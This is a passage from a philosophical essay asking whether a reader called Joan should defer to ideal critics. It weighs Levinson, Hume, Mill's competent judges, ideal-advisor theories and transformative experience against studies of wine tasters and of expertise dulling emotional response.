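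This result gives Levinson some support. If repetition had raised liking for Kinkade as well, a museum could in principle have led people to regard any painter as a master by showing his work often enough. Seeing a painting again may give people a chance to notice how good or bad it is, which would explain the result. But Kinkade is only one painter, and his pictures may become tiresome for reasons that don't apply to bad art in general. People who like his prints enough to hang them at home see them every day, and might respond differently from the people in the study.

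The two results are compatible, because repetition may decide which of many good paintings become famous even if it can't make a bad one popular. In that case, centuries of fame are decent evidence that a work is good, but much weaker evidence that it is better than some neglected work by a contemporary. Levinson's argument can still work, because a test for critics only needs a sample of good works, not all of the best ones.

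Robson also replies that repeated exposure affects first-hand judgements just as much, so nobody can use it to show that her own judgement is more reliable than the test of time. This is a fair answer to a pessimist about testimony, and it also applies to Joan, who has heard her favourite pop songs hundreds of times. But it doesn't help Levinson much. If repetition explained both why critics love Schubert and why Joan loves her pop songs, she would have no reason to exchange her songs for Schubert.

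### Whether skill with old works carries over to new ones

The fourth step is to rely on critics who have proved themselves on masterworks to judge everything else. A thermometer that is right in ice water and in boiling water is probably right at 60 degrees, but relying on it in a furnace would be rash. Similarly, someone who understands Homer and Schubert very well may be a poor guide to a new thriller.

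Hume himself is a discouraging example, since he knew the classics well but most modern critics disagree with him about Addison and Bunyan. Robson observes that later generations have often despised works that critics once praised highly, and have rediscovered others that critics ignored. People often give this as a reason for relying on the test of time. This is awkward for Levinson, who wants to trust time because critics are bad at judging new work, but then wants to trust critics about new work.

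Levinson can reply that many of the critics who made these mistakes would not have qualified as ideal, that he is appealing to what ideal critics agree on rather than to any one of them, and that their agreement only has to be better evidence than Joan could easily get elsewhere. But to show that their agreement is better evidence, we would need to know whether people who appreciate old masterworks especially well are also better than others at picking new works that last. We could take the critics of 1900 who wrote best about Homer and Shakespeare and check whether the new books they recommended have lasted better than those their colleagues recommended. The first three steps of the argument give us no reason to expect any particular result.

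Critics may also pass the test without having the skill. Students learn at school that *Hamlet* is great, and diligent ones also learn what to say about it. Robson thinks the extreme case, in which later critics slavishly copy earlier ones, can't be common because critics disagree so much, though he accepts that there is good evidence that their predecessors influence them. Even a moderate influence matters, because some candidates will have learned the answers in advance. Levinson's condition that ideal critics appreciate masterworks fully and for the right reasons makes the test harder to pass by rote. It would be harder still if Joan gave the candidate an unfamiliar poem by a great poet, with the name removed, and asked what was good about it.

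New genres are a bigger problem. To be safe, Robson only discusses works whose reputations have lasted for well over a century. By that standard, few films and no video games are old enough to use. Joan can probably find good critics of thrillers, since Wilkie Collins published *The Moonstone* in 1868. Even her friend's examples differ in age. Schubert died in 1828, but Proust's *Swann's Way* came out in 1913 and has only just reached the age that Robson uses. Joan would therefore rely more on recent critics for Proust than for Schubert.

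A skill that helps with one kind of work may not help with another, and can even get in the way. Zahrádka remarks that a decorator can distinguish more shades than he can, but may be no better at choosing colours for a room. Someone very sensitive to colour may see a painting by the American abstract painter Barnett Newman as separate patches where others see an even field. Someone very sensitive to sound may be unable to judge a heavy metal song. Training can also get in the way when it teaches a critic to look for the wrong things. According to Zahrádka, the Baule people of West Africa value art partly for showing the qualities of a good villager, such as health, cleanliness and hard work, and a European critic trained to look mainly for originality might miss what a Baule carver was trying to do.

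Critics can still be useful guides to new work. The fourth step is most plausible when the new work closely resembles the masterworks on which the critic proved herself, and it becomes a guess when the work is very different.

### From the critics' experience to Joan's

Suppose, though, that the first four steps are sound and the critics do get more from Proust than from thrillers. On Levinson's view, as Riggle summarises it, a work's aesthetic value is its capacity to give ideal critics rewarding experiences. Joan isn't an ideal critic. She has reason to want better experiences, as the fifth step claims, but she has reason to care what the critics prefer only if she can have some of those better experiences herself.

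Someone can perceive finer differences than other people do without giving them a reason to share her preferences. A few women, for example, have four kinds of colour-sensitive cell instead of the usual three, and can tell apart shades that look identical to everyone else. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* points out that nobody else feels any need to match these women's choices of paint, since we can't learn to see what they see. The women may even be worse off, because a wall that looks uniform to most people could look to them like a patchwork of clashing colours. If Joan were similarly unable to learn to perceive what the critics perceive, Levinson's argument would give her no reason to defer to them.

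Wieand raises a similar objection. According to the same essay, he doubts that people can change their taste substantially, and he thinks they fall into classes that can hardly enjoy each other's art. He also thinks that Hume's five traits are enough to identify the true judges without prior agreement about masterworks. On this view, the true judges have a different use, because comparing our preferences with theirs shows us what sort of people we are, and in particular whether our taste is good or bad.

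Levinson rejected this in *The Real Problem Sustained* (2003), and the essay agrees. It compares Wieand's view to caring about IQ. Most people care about their IQ, even though they can't do much to raise it, because they believe a high one helps with other things they want. If taste doesn't help with anything else, and Joan can't improve hers, it is hard to see why a low score should bother her. So Wieand's proposal gives the critics something to tell her but doesn't explain why she should want to know it.

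Wieand's doubt about whether taste can change is more serious than his alternative. Some people's tastes do change, as Nguyen's did when he stopped liking fast food after one trip. But one philosopher's change of taste in food doesn't tell us how many people who now enjoy thrillers could come to love Proust, or how long it would take them.

We can't learn this from the critics' own experience either, because of how the third step selects them. Imagine that a hundred people like Joan each spend two years reading Proust, Homer and Shakespeare. Thirty come to love these authors, and the other seventy give up. Only the thirty can qualify as ideal critics, and all thirty will truthfully report that it was worth it. If ninety-five had succeeded, they would all say the same. So Joan can learn from the agreement among ideal critics what success is like, but not how likely she is to succeed.

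The test of time partly makes up for this. If *Hamlet* has pleased very different audiences for four hundred years, including people with little education, Joan's chances of enjoying it can't be very low. But this helps only with the masterworks. A difficult new novel has no such record, so when critics recommend one, Joan has to rely on people selected for already having the taste she lacks.

The 2010 essay suggests a more modest approach, which is to treat the standard of taste as a prediction. People differ in how much they can enjoy a given work, and the typical level is a good guide to what Joan could get from it only if most people are close to that level. Levinson's argument therefore needs people to be fairly similar in what they could enjoy. The essay argues from everyday experience that they are, but that experience is mostly of works that people enjoy without much preparation.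 Kieran's doubt about whether anyone can know how his own idealised self would respond also applies here, since Joan is trying to predict the responses of someone with training she doesn't have.

Whether we call Joan "capable" of enjoying something also depends on how much effort we expect from her first. The essay calls it odd to describe someone as capable of appreciating a piece of avant-garde art if she would first need a couple of years of study. It also points out that after long training, it is hard to tell how much of the reward comes from the art and how much from the training. And Joan could spend those two years learning to cook or sail, which might be just as rewarding.

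So the argument probably gives her a good reason to try *Hamlet* or a Schubert song, where the record is long and she would lose only an evening. Her reason to spend years learning to enjoy difficult work is much weaker, and the critics' agreement does little to strengthen it. She would learn more from people who used to read what she reads and then made that effort, especially if some of them regretted it. John Stuart Mill likewise held that only people who know two kinds of pleasure are competent to judge which is better.

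## Whether someone who knows both kinds of work can rank them for everyone

A critic who recommends Schubert has usually heard plenty of pop songs, whereas Joan has heard very little Schubert. That seems to make the critic the better judge of which is more rewarding, and this is much of the reason Levinson's claim that critics can lead her to better experiences is appealing. Mill gave the idea its best-known form in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861).

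### Mill's competent judges

Mill held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things worth wanting for their own sake. Opponents had called this a doctrine fit for pigs, and he answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as in quantity. As Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, explains, Mill thought that only the feelings and judgement of experienced people could measure either. His argument goes roughly like this:

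1. If all or almost all the people who know two pleasures clearly prefer one of them, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable.
2. If they would accept more discontent to have it, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is superior in quality.
3. Only people who are equally acquainted with both pleasures, and equally able to enjoy both, are competent to judge.
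4. Such people strongly prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties, such as intellect and imagination.
5. So the pleasures of the higher faculties are superior in quality.

We can apply Mill's argument to taste by replacing the higher pleasures with Proust and the lower ones with thrillers. Joan knows only thrillers, so her preference for them doesn't count. The critics know both and prefer Proust, and Mill says there can be no appeal from the verdict of the only competent judges.

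Mill's evidence is about whole ways of life. He says that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, which is surely true, but someone who refuses can still prefer a thriller tonight. We would need separate evidence about what competent judges prefer to read, and how often.

It is also unclear who the competent judges are. In the passage reprinted in MIT Open Learning Library's *Reading for Lecture 2*, Mill says they must be "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both pleasures. He knew that many people give up their intellectual tastes as they get older, but he replied that their choice proved nothing because they had lost the capacity for such pleasures through lack of time or opportunity. But people also lose the capacity to enjoy simpler pleasures. After Nguyen's trip with his knowledgeable friend, burgers no longer appealed to him, so by Mill's condition he is not competent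 to compare burgers with finer food. If the condition applies in both directions, it also disqualifies every critic who can no longer enjoy a thriller.

That leaves people who still enjoy both kinds of work. The poet W. H. Auden confessed in a 1948 essay that he was addicted to detective stories, and that once he began one he couldn't work or sleep until he finished it. Mill doubted that anyone who remained open to both kinds of pleasure had ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower", and he could reply that an addict isn't calm. Still, Auden is about as competent a judge as we could find, and he doesn't seem to have steadily preferred the higher pleasure.

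### Two listeners and two works

A more basic problem is that Joan and the critic get different things from the same songs. Suppose we could score out of ten how worthwhile an hour of listening is for each of them. The numbers here are invented.

| | An hour of pop songs | An hour of Schubert |
|---|---|---|
| Joan | 7 | 3 |
| The critic | 4 | 9 |

Joan scores pop songs 7 and Schubert 3, while the critic scores Schubert 9 and pop songs 4. Both are right about what they get from each. The critic can truthfully say that she has heard both kinds of music and finds Schubert far more rewarding. But her low score for pop songs measures only what she gets from them, and Joan gets nearly twice as much.

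If Joan wants to know whether to become more like the critic, she should compare the 7 she gets from pop songs now with the 9 she might get from Schubert later. She would gain two points, far fewer than the five by which the critic prefers Schubert. If the critic got 6 from Schubert instead of 9, she would still prefer it to pop songs, from which she gets 4, and would still recommend it to Joan in good faith. But Joan would then be exchanging a 7 for a 6. So we can't tell from the critic's preference whether Joan would be better off sharing it.

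Hume's example of an inexperienced admirer of crude ballads suggests why a critic might give popular work a low score. Comparing ballads with better works makes the admirer a better judge of them, but it also deprives him of the pleasure he took in them as a novice. Similarly, someone reading her two-hundredth murder mystery may guess the culprit in the third chapter, while a less experienced reader is still enjoying the suspense.

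If we can't put two people's experiences on one scale, as someone might object, it makes no sense to say that the critic's 9 is higher than Joan's 7, but it also makes no sense to tell Joan that the critic's experiences are more worth having than hers. It doesn't help to say, with Mill, that the critic's pleasure is better in quality rather than larger, because the scores can measure quality and the critic will still be comparing Schubert with pop songs as she herself hears them.

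The example assumes that the critic has lost some of her enjoyment of pop songs. If she still gets a 7 from them, her preference for Schubert is exactly the comparison Joan needs, which is a good reason to take Mill's condition seriously.

### Asking a better-informed Joan

Perhaps Joan should ignore the critic and ask what she herself would prefer if she knew more. Full-information theories of well-being build on this idea. On these theories, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew all about her options, including what it would be like to live through each one. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, but eating it could still be good for her if she would love the taste. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces these theories back to Mill's competent judges.

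Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleanses her palate between flavours, varies the order, and makes sure she is equally hungry for each. These precautions give her an accurate impression of every flavour without her needing to know in advance which one she ought to prefer. The test is a good model for choosing between two flavours, or between two thrillers, but a critic can't set aside twenty years of listening to Schubert before she hears a pop song.

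The informed version of a person may also want things that are no use to the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. That self would like a hard problem to work on, which the labourer wouldn't want. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed treating the informed self as an adviser. On his view, what is good for the labourer is what his informed self, considering the labourer's actual situation, would want him to want.

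Shemmer thinks the adviser needs some standard for adapting his own preferences to the person he is advising. Suppose the adviser has a trained palate and loves expensive wine, but knows that the other person wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. He could recommend everything he likes except what that person won't enjoy. Shemmer objects that this standard relies on pleasure and well-being, which the theory is supposed to explain. That is a serious objection to a definition of well-being, but Joan isn't trying to define anything and would be glad of an adviser who could predict what she will enjoy.

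Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that nobody could be fully informed in the required way, because having one experience can make another unavailable. He later gave the example that someone who has kissed many people can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel says that the limitations these theories remove play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Joan's inexperience is one such limitation, and some of her pleasure in a thriller depends on it.

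One way round this is to imagine that the adviser lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before the next, and remembers them all at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which compares these theories with a machine ethics proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, sets out Sobel's doubts. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, so the adviser may still misjudge it. The process might also drive him mad. And if he has known something close to perfection, he may decide that the original person is so limited that she would be better off dead. Joan's critic is unlikely to go that far, but he may pity her for reading thrillers because he compares her evenings with his own and forgets how much she enjoys them.

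Sobel also points out that there would be many advisers, since a person's outlook changes over time. Hume had similarly noticed that favourite authors change with age, and suggested Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. The essay proposes letting the different versions of a person vote and bargain, as in a parliament. This would give Joan an answer, but as the essay concedes, each version would still lack the experience to compare its own life with all the others.

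### Whether the informed Joan speaks for Joan

Rosati (1995) raised a related problem about comparing lives, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. Fully appreciating either life normally takes a certain sort of person, and an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

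Developing a taste in art seems to fall somewhere between trying liquorice and choosing what sort of person to be. Hearing one Schubert song is like the first. Years of training are more like the second, but most people who learn to love Schubert can still enjoy a good tune.

Rosati's other objection is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and even if the adviser were possible, she might not care what the adviser wants. In Norlin's example, a woman who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to. Joan could make the same argument about an imaginary version of herself who adores Proust.

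Sobel's later paper contains a partial answer. If he would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, it already suits him, even if he has no desire for it now. He says only a very odd person would refuse to ask the locals about restaurants on the grounds that the desires their answers gave her would be alien to her. That seems right about butter pecan, but Joan has already tried Proust with the taste she has, and found him slow. The imaginary Joan likes him because her taste has changed, so her liking him doesn't show that he suits Joan now.

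Rosati was unsure how far to press this objection. According to Shemmer, she allows that the informed self can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made us want its opinion. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to her that a person's ideals are among her present motivations. Joan may enjoy only thrillers but wish she were the kind of person who enjoys difficult books. If so, the informed Joan's love of Proust matters to her. If she has no such wish and no curiosity, it is hard to see why an imaginary person's preferences should move her more than a real critic's.

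### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a one-time chance to become a vampire, of a kind that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You ask your friends and family for advice and discover that they are all vampires already. They tell you it is the best thing ever, but they now have vampire tastes that you don't share.

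The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two kinds of change in Paul's work. Someone who tastes durian, a foul-smelling fruit that people tend to love or despise, learns what it tastes like and how much she values it, which no description could have told her. Paul calls this an epistemic transformation. A personal transformation changes a person's core preferences, values or goals. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, treats trying any new work of art as epistemically transformative, and says he would try durian even if he expected to dislike it, just to know what it was like. Joan can find out in an afternoon what reading Proust is like. Learning to love him could be a modest personal transformation.

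That raises the question of whose preferences should guide her. Bykvist, discussing Paul, gives the example of someone deciding whether to have a child, who could consult either her present career-driven self or the family-oriented person she expects to become. Joan now prefers the thrillers. After some years of practice she would prefer Proust, but she will only acquire that preference if she decides to practise. It would be arbitrary to favour the later preference just because it comes later, since people can also acquire worse tastes.

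*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that we often know enough about a new experience from its resemblance to familiar ones. This seems convincing for epistemic transformation, the paper's main subject. Joan may remember how she came to like olives, or a television series that bored her for four episodes and then became a favourite, and she can use these memories to estimate her chances of coming to like Proust. But she can't work out from them whether her present or her future preferences should count.

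It helps that taste usually changes slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* makes this point about love. Smiling at someone, having coffee and having dinner are each unremarkable, but decades later the couple have a life together that they couldn't have imagined at the start. Joan can read another fifty pages and then decide whether to go on. Each time she decides, she will be almost the same person she was a month before, and will remember quite well what she enjoyed then. This is much safer than becoming a vampire, but it doesn't guarantee a good result, because someone who drinks a little more alcohol each year may also approve of every step.

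Kieran doubts that anyone can know their own idealised self, partly because of a similar change. He argues that becoming a better appreciator reshapes a person's aesthetic character as well as refining it. Suppose Joan takes up Russian novels after her mother's death, or instead discovers opera with a new husband. Either route might give her all five of Hume's traits, but she might feel quite differently about *Swann's Way* depending on which she took. She can't now know which of these people she would become, so she can't know how her ideal counterpart would respond to the book.

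We could stipulate that the counterpart has superhuman abilities. Kieran replies that this only partly solves the problem and undermines a central reason for appealing to idealised people. He may be thinking that we can recognise an ideal critic as someone like us who has had more practice and makes fewer mistakes. A being who could occupy every human point of view would not be much like us. Kieran concludes that we should reject accounts that explain artistic value through people's responses, insofar as they need ideal critics.

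Kieran's claim is about what people can reliably know in practice, which leaves room for rough guesses. Joan may have no idea whether she would come to prefer Proust to Tolstoy, but she can be fairly confident that she would never prefer McGonagall to either. So his argument counts more strongly against fine rankings of good works than against the claim that some works are much better than others.

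### What people whose taste has changed can tell her

Many critics began by liking what Joan likes. A critic who loved pop songs at fifteen and Schubert at forty has had both experiences Joan wants to compare, and can try to compare them from memory. *Against utilitarianism*, an online survey of replies to Sobel, reports that Beaulieu thinks a good enough memory would let someone appreciate differing points of view. It also reports Stephen Campbell's answer that we make rough comparisons all the time, even between flavours of ice cream, and that a ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise.

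Campbell is right that Joan doesn't need precision. If pop songs gave the critic a 7 at fifteen and Schubert gives her a 9 now, a vague memory might be enough to get the order right. But her memory may be biased as well as vague. She may remember playing a song forty times in a week but not what she liked about it, and she may be embarrassed by it now. A diary from the time would be better evidence than her memory, and someone whose taste changed last year would be a better witness than someone whose taste changed decades ago.

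If thousands of people say that their lives improved when they learned to enjoy difficult music, that is better evidence than one person's memory. We should discount it somewhat, because people who tried and gave up don't become critics. Paul's vampire example gives another reason to discount it. If an experience changes what people value, they may approve of it afterwards whether or not it was good for them, and this is as true of a thousand people as of ten. Joan should therefore also ask people who went the other way, such as former students of literature who now read only thrillers. If they are equally pleased with the change, she can't learn much from either group's satisfaction. Mill's reply that they have lost the capacity for higher pleasures fails unless he says something similar about critics who can no longer enjoy thrillers.

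Few people who love Schubert wish they had never learned to, but this isn't strong evidence that the change was worth it, because we would see the same thing if it wasn't. Suppose a critic gets a 6 from Schubert and a 4 from pop songs. When she imagines going back, she naturally imagines evenings with only the pop songs she now finds dull, and she doesn't want that. But going back would mean becoming someone who gets a 7 from them. Hardly anyone wants to exchange her present taste for another, and Joan is as reluctant as the critic. If the critic's reluctance counts in favour of Schubert, Joan's should count in favour of pop songs.

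The most useful witnesses are people who learned to love Schubert and still enjoy pop songs about as much as before. They don't have to rely on distant memories to compare the two, and they haven't given up an old pleasure that they might now disparage. If most of them say they get more from Schubert, Joan has a fairly good reason to think that she could too, provided she is enough like them. She would still need to know how much more, and whether it would be worth the effort of learning.

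## Whether following critics brings more enjoyment

Joan may not care which pleasures are higher and may simply want to enjoy her evenings more. The most straightforward answer to Levinson's question is that she will if she follows the critics. Hume might have liked this answer, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he took the fine arts to exist mainly for our enjoyment. It is also partly a factual claim, so we can ask how much people with trained taste enjoy what they hear and drink, and what they gave up to acquire that taste.

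### Enjoyment and richness

Enjoyment here means how pleasant an experience is while it lasts. Richness means how much the experience contains that is worth having, whether or not it is pleasant. The two often go together, but a good production of *King Lear* is rich without being very pleasant. The audience watches a duke put out an old man's eyes, and later sees Lear carry in his dead daughter. A woman watching may be upset for much of the three hours, feel very glad that she came, and have no wish to see the play again for years. If we asked her every ten minutes how pleasant the experience was, she would probably rate an average sitcom higher than the play.

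Someone might reply that the distress is itself a kind of pleasure. Hume wrote in an earlier essay, *Of the Delicacy of Taste and Passion*, that the arts produce "an agreeable melancholy". That describes well what many people get from a sad song, but it doesn't fit *Lear* very well. For about a century and a half after 1681, English theatres mostly staged a version by Nahum Tate in which Lear's daughter Cordelia survives. Audiences presumably found this more pleasant. Critics today overwhelmingly prefer Shakespeare's ending, and they may well be right, but not because it is more enjoyable.

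So a critic who sends Joan to *Lear* is recommending it for its richness. Levinson's argument about experiences worth having could survive even if the critics' favourites were less pleasant than hers. But anyone who promises her more enjoyment and then, when she complains, says that the works are richer has switched to a different reason for following critics. Aesthetic hedonists often use "pleasure" broadly enough to cover both enjoyment and richness, but Joan has just got home from a bad day at work and needs to know which one she is being offered.

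### Five hundred hours of listening

Even if the critics' favourites are more enjoyable once you know how to listen to them, Joan has to learn first. Suppose she will listen to music for 500 hours over the next few years. Familiar music gives her 6 units of enjoyment an hour. Demanding music, such as Schubert's late string quartets, would give her 4 units an hour while she is learning to follow it and 8 afterwards, and the learning takes 100 hours. (These numbers are invented too, and are separate from the earlier scores out of ten.)

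If she stays with familiar music, she gets 500 × 6 = 3,000 units. If she switches, she gets 100 × 4 = 400 while learning and 400 × 8 = 3,200 afterwards, which makes 3,600. Switching is better by 600 units.

Joan gets 2 fewer units of enjoyment from each hour of learning than from an hour of familiar music, and 2 more from each hour afterwards. She therefore breaks even if learning takes 250 hours, half the total, and loses if it takes longer. For the same reason, someone who expects to listen for only 200 hours gains nothing if learning takes 100 of them. The later enjoyment must also be large enough to make up for what she loses while learning. If learning takes 100 hours, Joan needs 2,600 units from the remaining 400 hours, or 6.5 an hour, to match what she would get from familiar music. If she ended up getting 6.2 units an hour from Schubert, she would prefer him to her old songs but would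 have had less enjoyment in total than if she had kept listening to them.

But suppose she gives the quartets their full 100 hours, still doesn't enjoy them, and goes back to familiar music. She then gets 400 + 2,400 = 2,800 units, which is 200 fewer than if she had never tried. Since success gains her 600 units and failure loses her 200, trying raises her expected enjoyment only if her chance of success is above 25 percent.

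If she can tell after 20 hours that she is going to fail, she loses only 40 units by trying, and the chance of success she needs drops to about 6 percent. This is a good argument for trying things briefly, but people may stop at a misleading moment. Northeastern University describes a study in which Rocklage and colleagues examined years of reviews by about 30,000 wine drinkers, 50,000 beer drinkers and 12,000 users of cosmetics. They found a U-shaped dip in reviewers' confidence, which led people to switch to something else. Changing brands of beer isn't the same as giving up on Schubert, but a beginner who feels less sure of herself after 20 hours shouldn't necessarily conclude that she has no ear for him.

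Most importantly, the model leaves out how training affects her enjoyment of her old favourites. It assumes that she never hears them again after switching, but she will hear pop songs in shops, at parties and in her friends' cars. If that comes to another 200 hours, and training has reduced her enjoyment of them by 3 units an hour, she loses 600 units, which cancels her whole gain. Training could also spoil the songs for people who never come to enjoy Schubert. If a failed learner goes back to music that now gives her 5 units an hour instead of 6, she gets only 2,400 units, and the chance of success has to exceed 50 percent for training to be worthwhile.

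The model also treats all hours of listening as alike. Joan may want a quartet on Sunday afternoon and a pop song while she chops onions, so she should do some of each rather than switch. She might tire of the quartets after 200 hours, but she might also enjoy the learning itself, or find that it makes a lot of other music easier to follow. We could add all of this to the calculation, but the result would still depend mainly on the 4, the 6 and the 8, so it would help to know how much enjoyment real people get before and after training.

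### How trained and untrained drinkers rate expensive wine

Wine is a useful test because people can taste it without knowing its price or what anyone has said about it. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. The 506 tasters, all unpaid volunteers, tried 523 wines that cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. Neither the taster nor the person pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters answered "Overall, how do you find the wine?" with "Bad", "Okay", "Good" or "Great", which the researchers scored from 1 to 4. About 12 percent of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

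Untrained drinkers liked expensive wine slightly less than cheap wine. The researchers estimated that when one wine cost ten times as much as another, untrained drinkers would rate it four points lower on a 100-point scale, and trained drinkers seven points higher. The seven-point estimate is uncertain, because a difference that large would appear nearly one time in ten even if price had no effect on trained drinkers' ratings. The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger.

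Price is only a rough proxy for critics' opinions, although Goldstein and colleagues cite several studies in which experts tend to prefer more expensive wines. If we accept that proxy, an untrained drinker who buys what the critics like should expect to enjoy it no more than a cheap bottle, and perhaps a little less. This counts against telling Joan to follow the critics' choices straight away, but it leaves open whether she would do better after a course.

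We can get a rough idea by putting two prices into the researchers' equations. On their scale from 1 to 4, the predicted ratings are:

| | A $10 bottle | A $100 bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained drinkers | 2.23 | 2.12 |
| Trained drinkers | 2.10 | 2.30 |

Trained drinkers clearly prefer the $100 bottle. But Joan needs to compare an untrained drinker's rating of a $10 bottle, 2.23, with a trained drinker's rating of a $100 bottle, 2.30. That is a very small improvement for the price of a course and another $90 a bottle. The model also predicts that trained drinkers will rate any wine under $25.70 lower than untrained drinkers will. When the researchers set aside the cheapest and most expensive tenths of their sample, the remaining wines all cost between $6 and $15. So trained drinkers were less satisfied than untrained ones with most of the wines in the study, and probably with most of what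 people drink on a weeknight.

These figures are weak evidence. Few of the wines cost close to $100, so the predictions at that price rest on little data, and price and training together explained only about half a percent of the variation in ratings. We also can't be sure that "Good" means the same thing to a sommelier as to an untrained drinker, which is a long-standing problem in comparing people's experiences. The question on the form is ambiguous too. An untrained drinker probably took it to ask how much she liked the wine, while someone who had just taken a course may have taken it to ask how good the wine was.

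Another problem is that the trained drinkers chose to take wine courses rather than being assigned to them. Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether these drinkers acquired their taste or were born with an ability that drew them to the courses. If the difference was mostly inborn, Joan could take the same course and still like the same wine as before.

Earlier experiments by Roman Weil, which the paper describes, suggest that many people wouldn't notice the difference anyway. He gave each taster three containers of wine, two of them the same, and asked which one was different. One experiment compared a good vintage with a bad one, and another compared a producer's reserve and regular bottlings. About 40 percent of the tasters picked the right container, when a third would have done so by guessing. Those who could tell the wines apart were about as likely to prefer the worse vintage as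 the better one, so noticing a difference evidently wasn't enough to make them share the critics' preferences.

Critics could immediately increase Joan's enjoyment in one way, by persuading her that her wine is a fine one. Other experiments have found that people enjoy the same wine more when they think it is expensive. The pleasure seems real, since it appeared in brain scans as well as in what people reported. But a false price tag works as well as a true one, so this effect gives Joan a reason to believe that her wine is a fine one, but no reason to care whether the critics are right.

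### Whether expertise dulls feeling

The wine study compared people at one moment, but Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2021), in *Emotionally Numb*, followed some consumers as they learned. They drew on more than 700,000 consumers and 6 million observations, and concluded that people feel less intense emotion about films, photographs, wine and beer as they become more expert in them.

The researchers measured emotion mostly by the words people used. Kellogg Insight's *Expertise Can Be a Buzzkill* (2021), an article from the business school where two of them teach, explains that a computer program gave each review an emotionality score from zero to nine. "Loved" scores 8.26 and "enjoyable" 6.58. In 13 years of reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes, professional film critics' reviews scored 0.126 lower on average than the public's. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the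 length of the review, the year of the film and how favourable the review was. On two sites where people log notes on the wine and beer they drink, each user's notes became less emotional with every additional drink they logged, whether or not they liked it.

The gap for film critics is small, about a thirteenth of the distance between "loved" and "enjoyable". It may also reflect how critics write more than how they feel, since editors pay them to explain a film to strangers and "I loved it" explains little. The evidence from wine and beer drinkers is harder to dismiss, because they mostly wrote notes for themselves and each other. But someone who has written hundreds of notes may be tired of writing them and still enjoy the beer.

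More importantly, emotional intensity isn't the same as enjoyment. "Perfect" is as favourable as "loved" but less emotional, and the drinkers' notes about beers they disliked also became calmer. An expert who is less thrilled by good wine and less annoyed by bad wine could be better or worse off overall, depending on how much of each he drinks. The woman watching *Lear* would get a very high score for emotion and a low one for pleasantness.

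The researchers also ran an online experiment on photographs with 601 people. Everyone described six photographs by choosing adjectives from a list of 42. Half then took a short course on the basics of photography, such as composition and colour, and the other half took one on wine. Everyone then described six new photographs. People who took the photography course and said they had used it chose adjectives about 0.1 points less emotional than before. There was no such drop among people who took it but said they hadn't used it, or among those who took the wine course.

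This is better evidence than the reviews, because the researchers decided who took which course. But they didn't decide who would use what they learned. Those who used it may already have been more analytical, or may have thought that experts are supposed to sound detached. The course also took only one sitting, so the results are about beginners. For Joan's 500 hours, they give some support to the idea that learning is less fun than just listening, but they don't show how she would feel after 100 hours.

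A last experiment suggests that the loss isn't permanent. Of 196 people looking at photographs, those who considered themselves more expert chose less emotional words, as before. When the researchers asked people to concentrate on their feelings, the difference disappeared. Rocklage and colleagues infer that experts feel less when they are using their expertise, and can recover the feeling by setting it aside. People told to concentrate on their feelings may also simply choose more emotional words. But if the inference is correct, Joan could study how a quartet is put together on Tuesday and stop analysing it on Friday. Nordgren avoids reading about things he enjoys because he doesn't want to spoil them. His results don't seem to require that much caution, since the people who had learned about photography and didn't apply it were no worse off.

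### Supertasters and the price of fine perception

Hume's case for the critics rests especially on delicacy, and some people's tongues are unusually sensitive. *Super taster*, an account by a researcher at the Crossmodal Research Laboratory in Oxford, describes the usual test for this sensitivity, in which the researcher places a strip of filter paper coated with a bitter chemical on the person's tongue. About a third of people taste nothing, another third taste something but don't mind it much, and the remaining third, the "supertasters", find it very bitter.

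Supertasters would have done well at the wine tasting in Hume's story of Sancho's kinsmen, but they don't obviously enjoy food more. Foods that other people find pleasantly sharp, such as grapefruit or Brussels sprouts, can be too bitter for them to eat. They perceive something that is really there, and they are worse off for it. A supertaster could learn to predict how a dish will taste to everyone else, and might then become a very good restaurant critic, but this wouldn't make sprouts taste any better to her.

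The comparison with art is limited because supertasters are born with their extra sensitivity, which is mostly to tastes that people tend to dislike. A trained listener presumably notices more of the good things in a quartet as well as more of the wrong notes. The example therefore shows that finer perception doesn't always bring more pleasure, but it is weak evidence of how often it does so in music.

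In his essay on delicacy, Hume acknowledges that a person of delicate taste feels the faults of a poem as keenly as its beauties, and that this sensitivity "enlarges the sphere both of our happiness and misery". He recommends it anyway, because we have a good deal of control over what we read and whom we spend time with. By contrast, he thinks delicacy of passion, a tendency to be overjoyed by good luck and crushed by bad, is a misfortune because we can't choose our luck.

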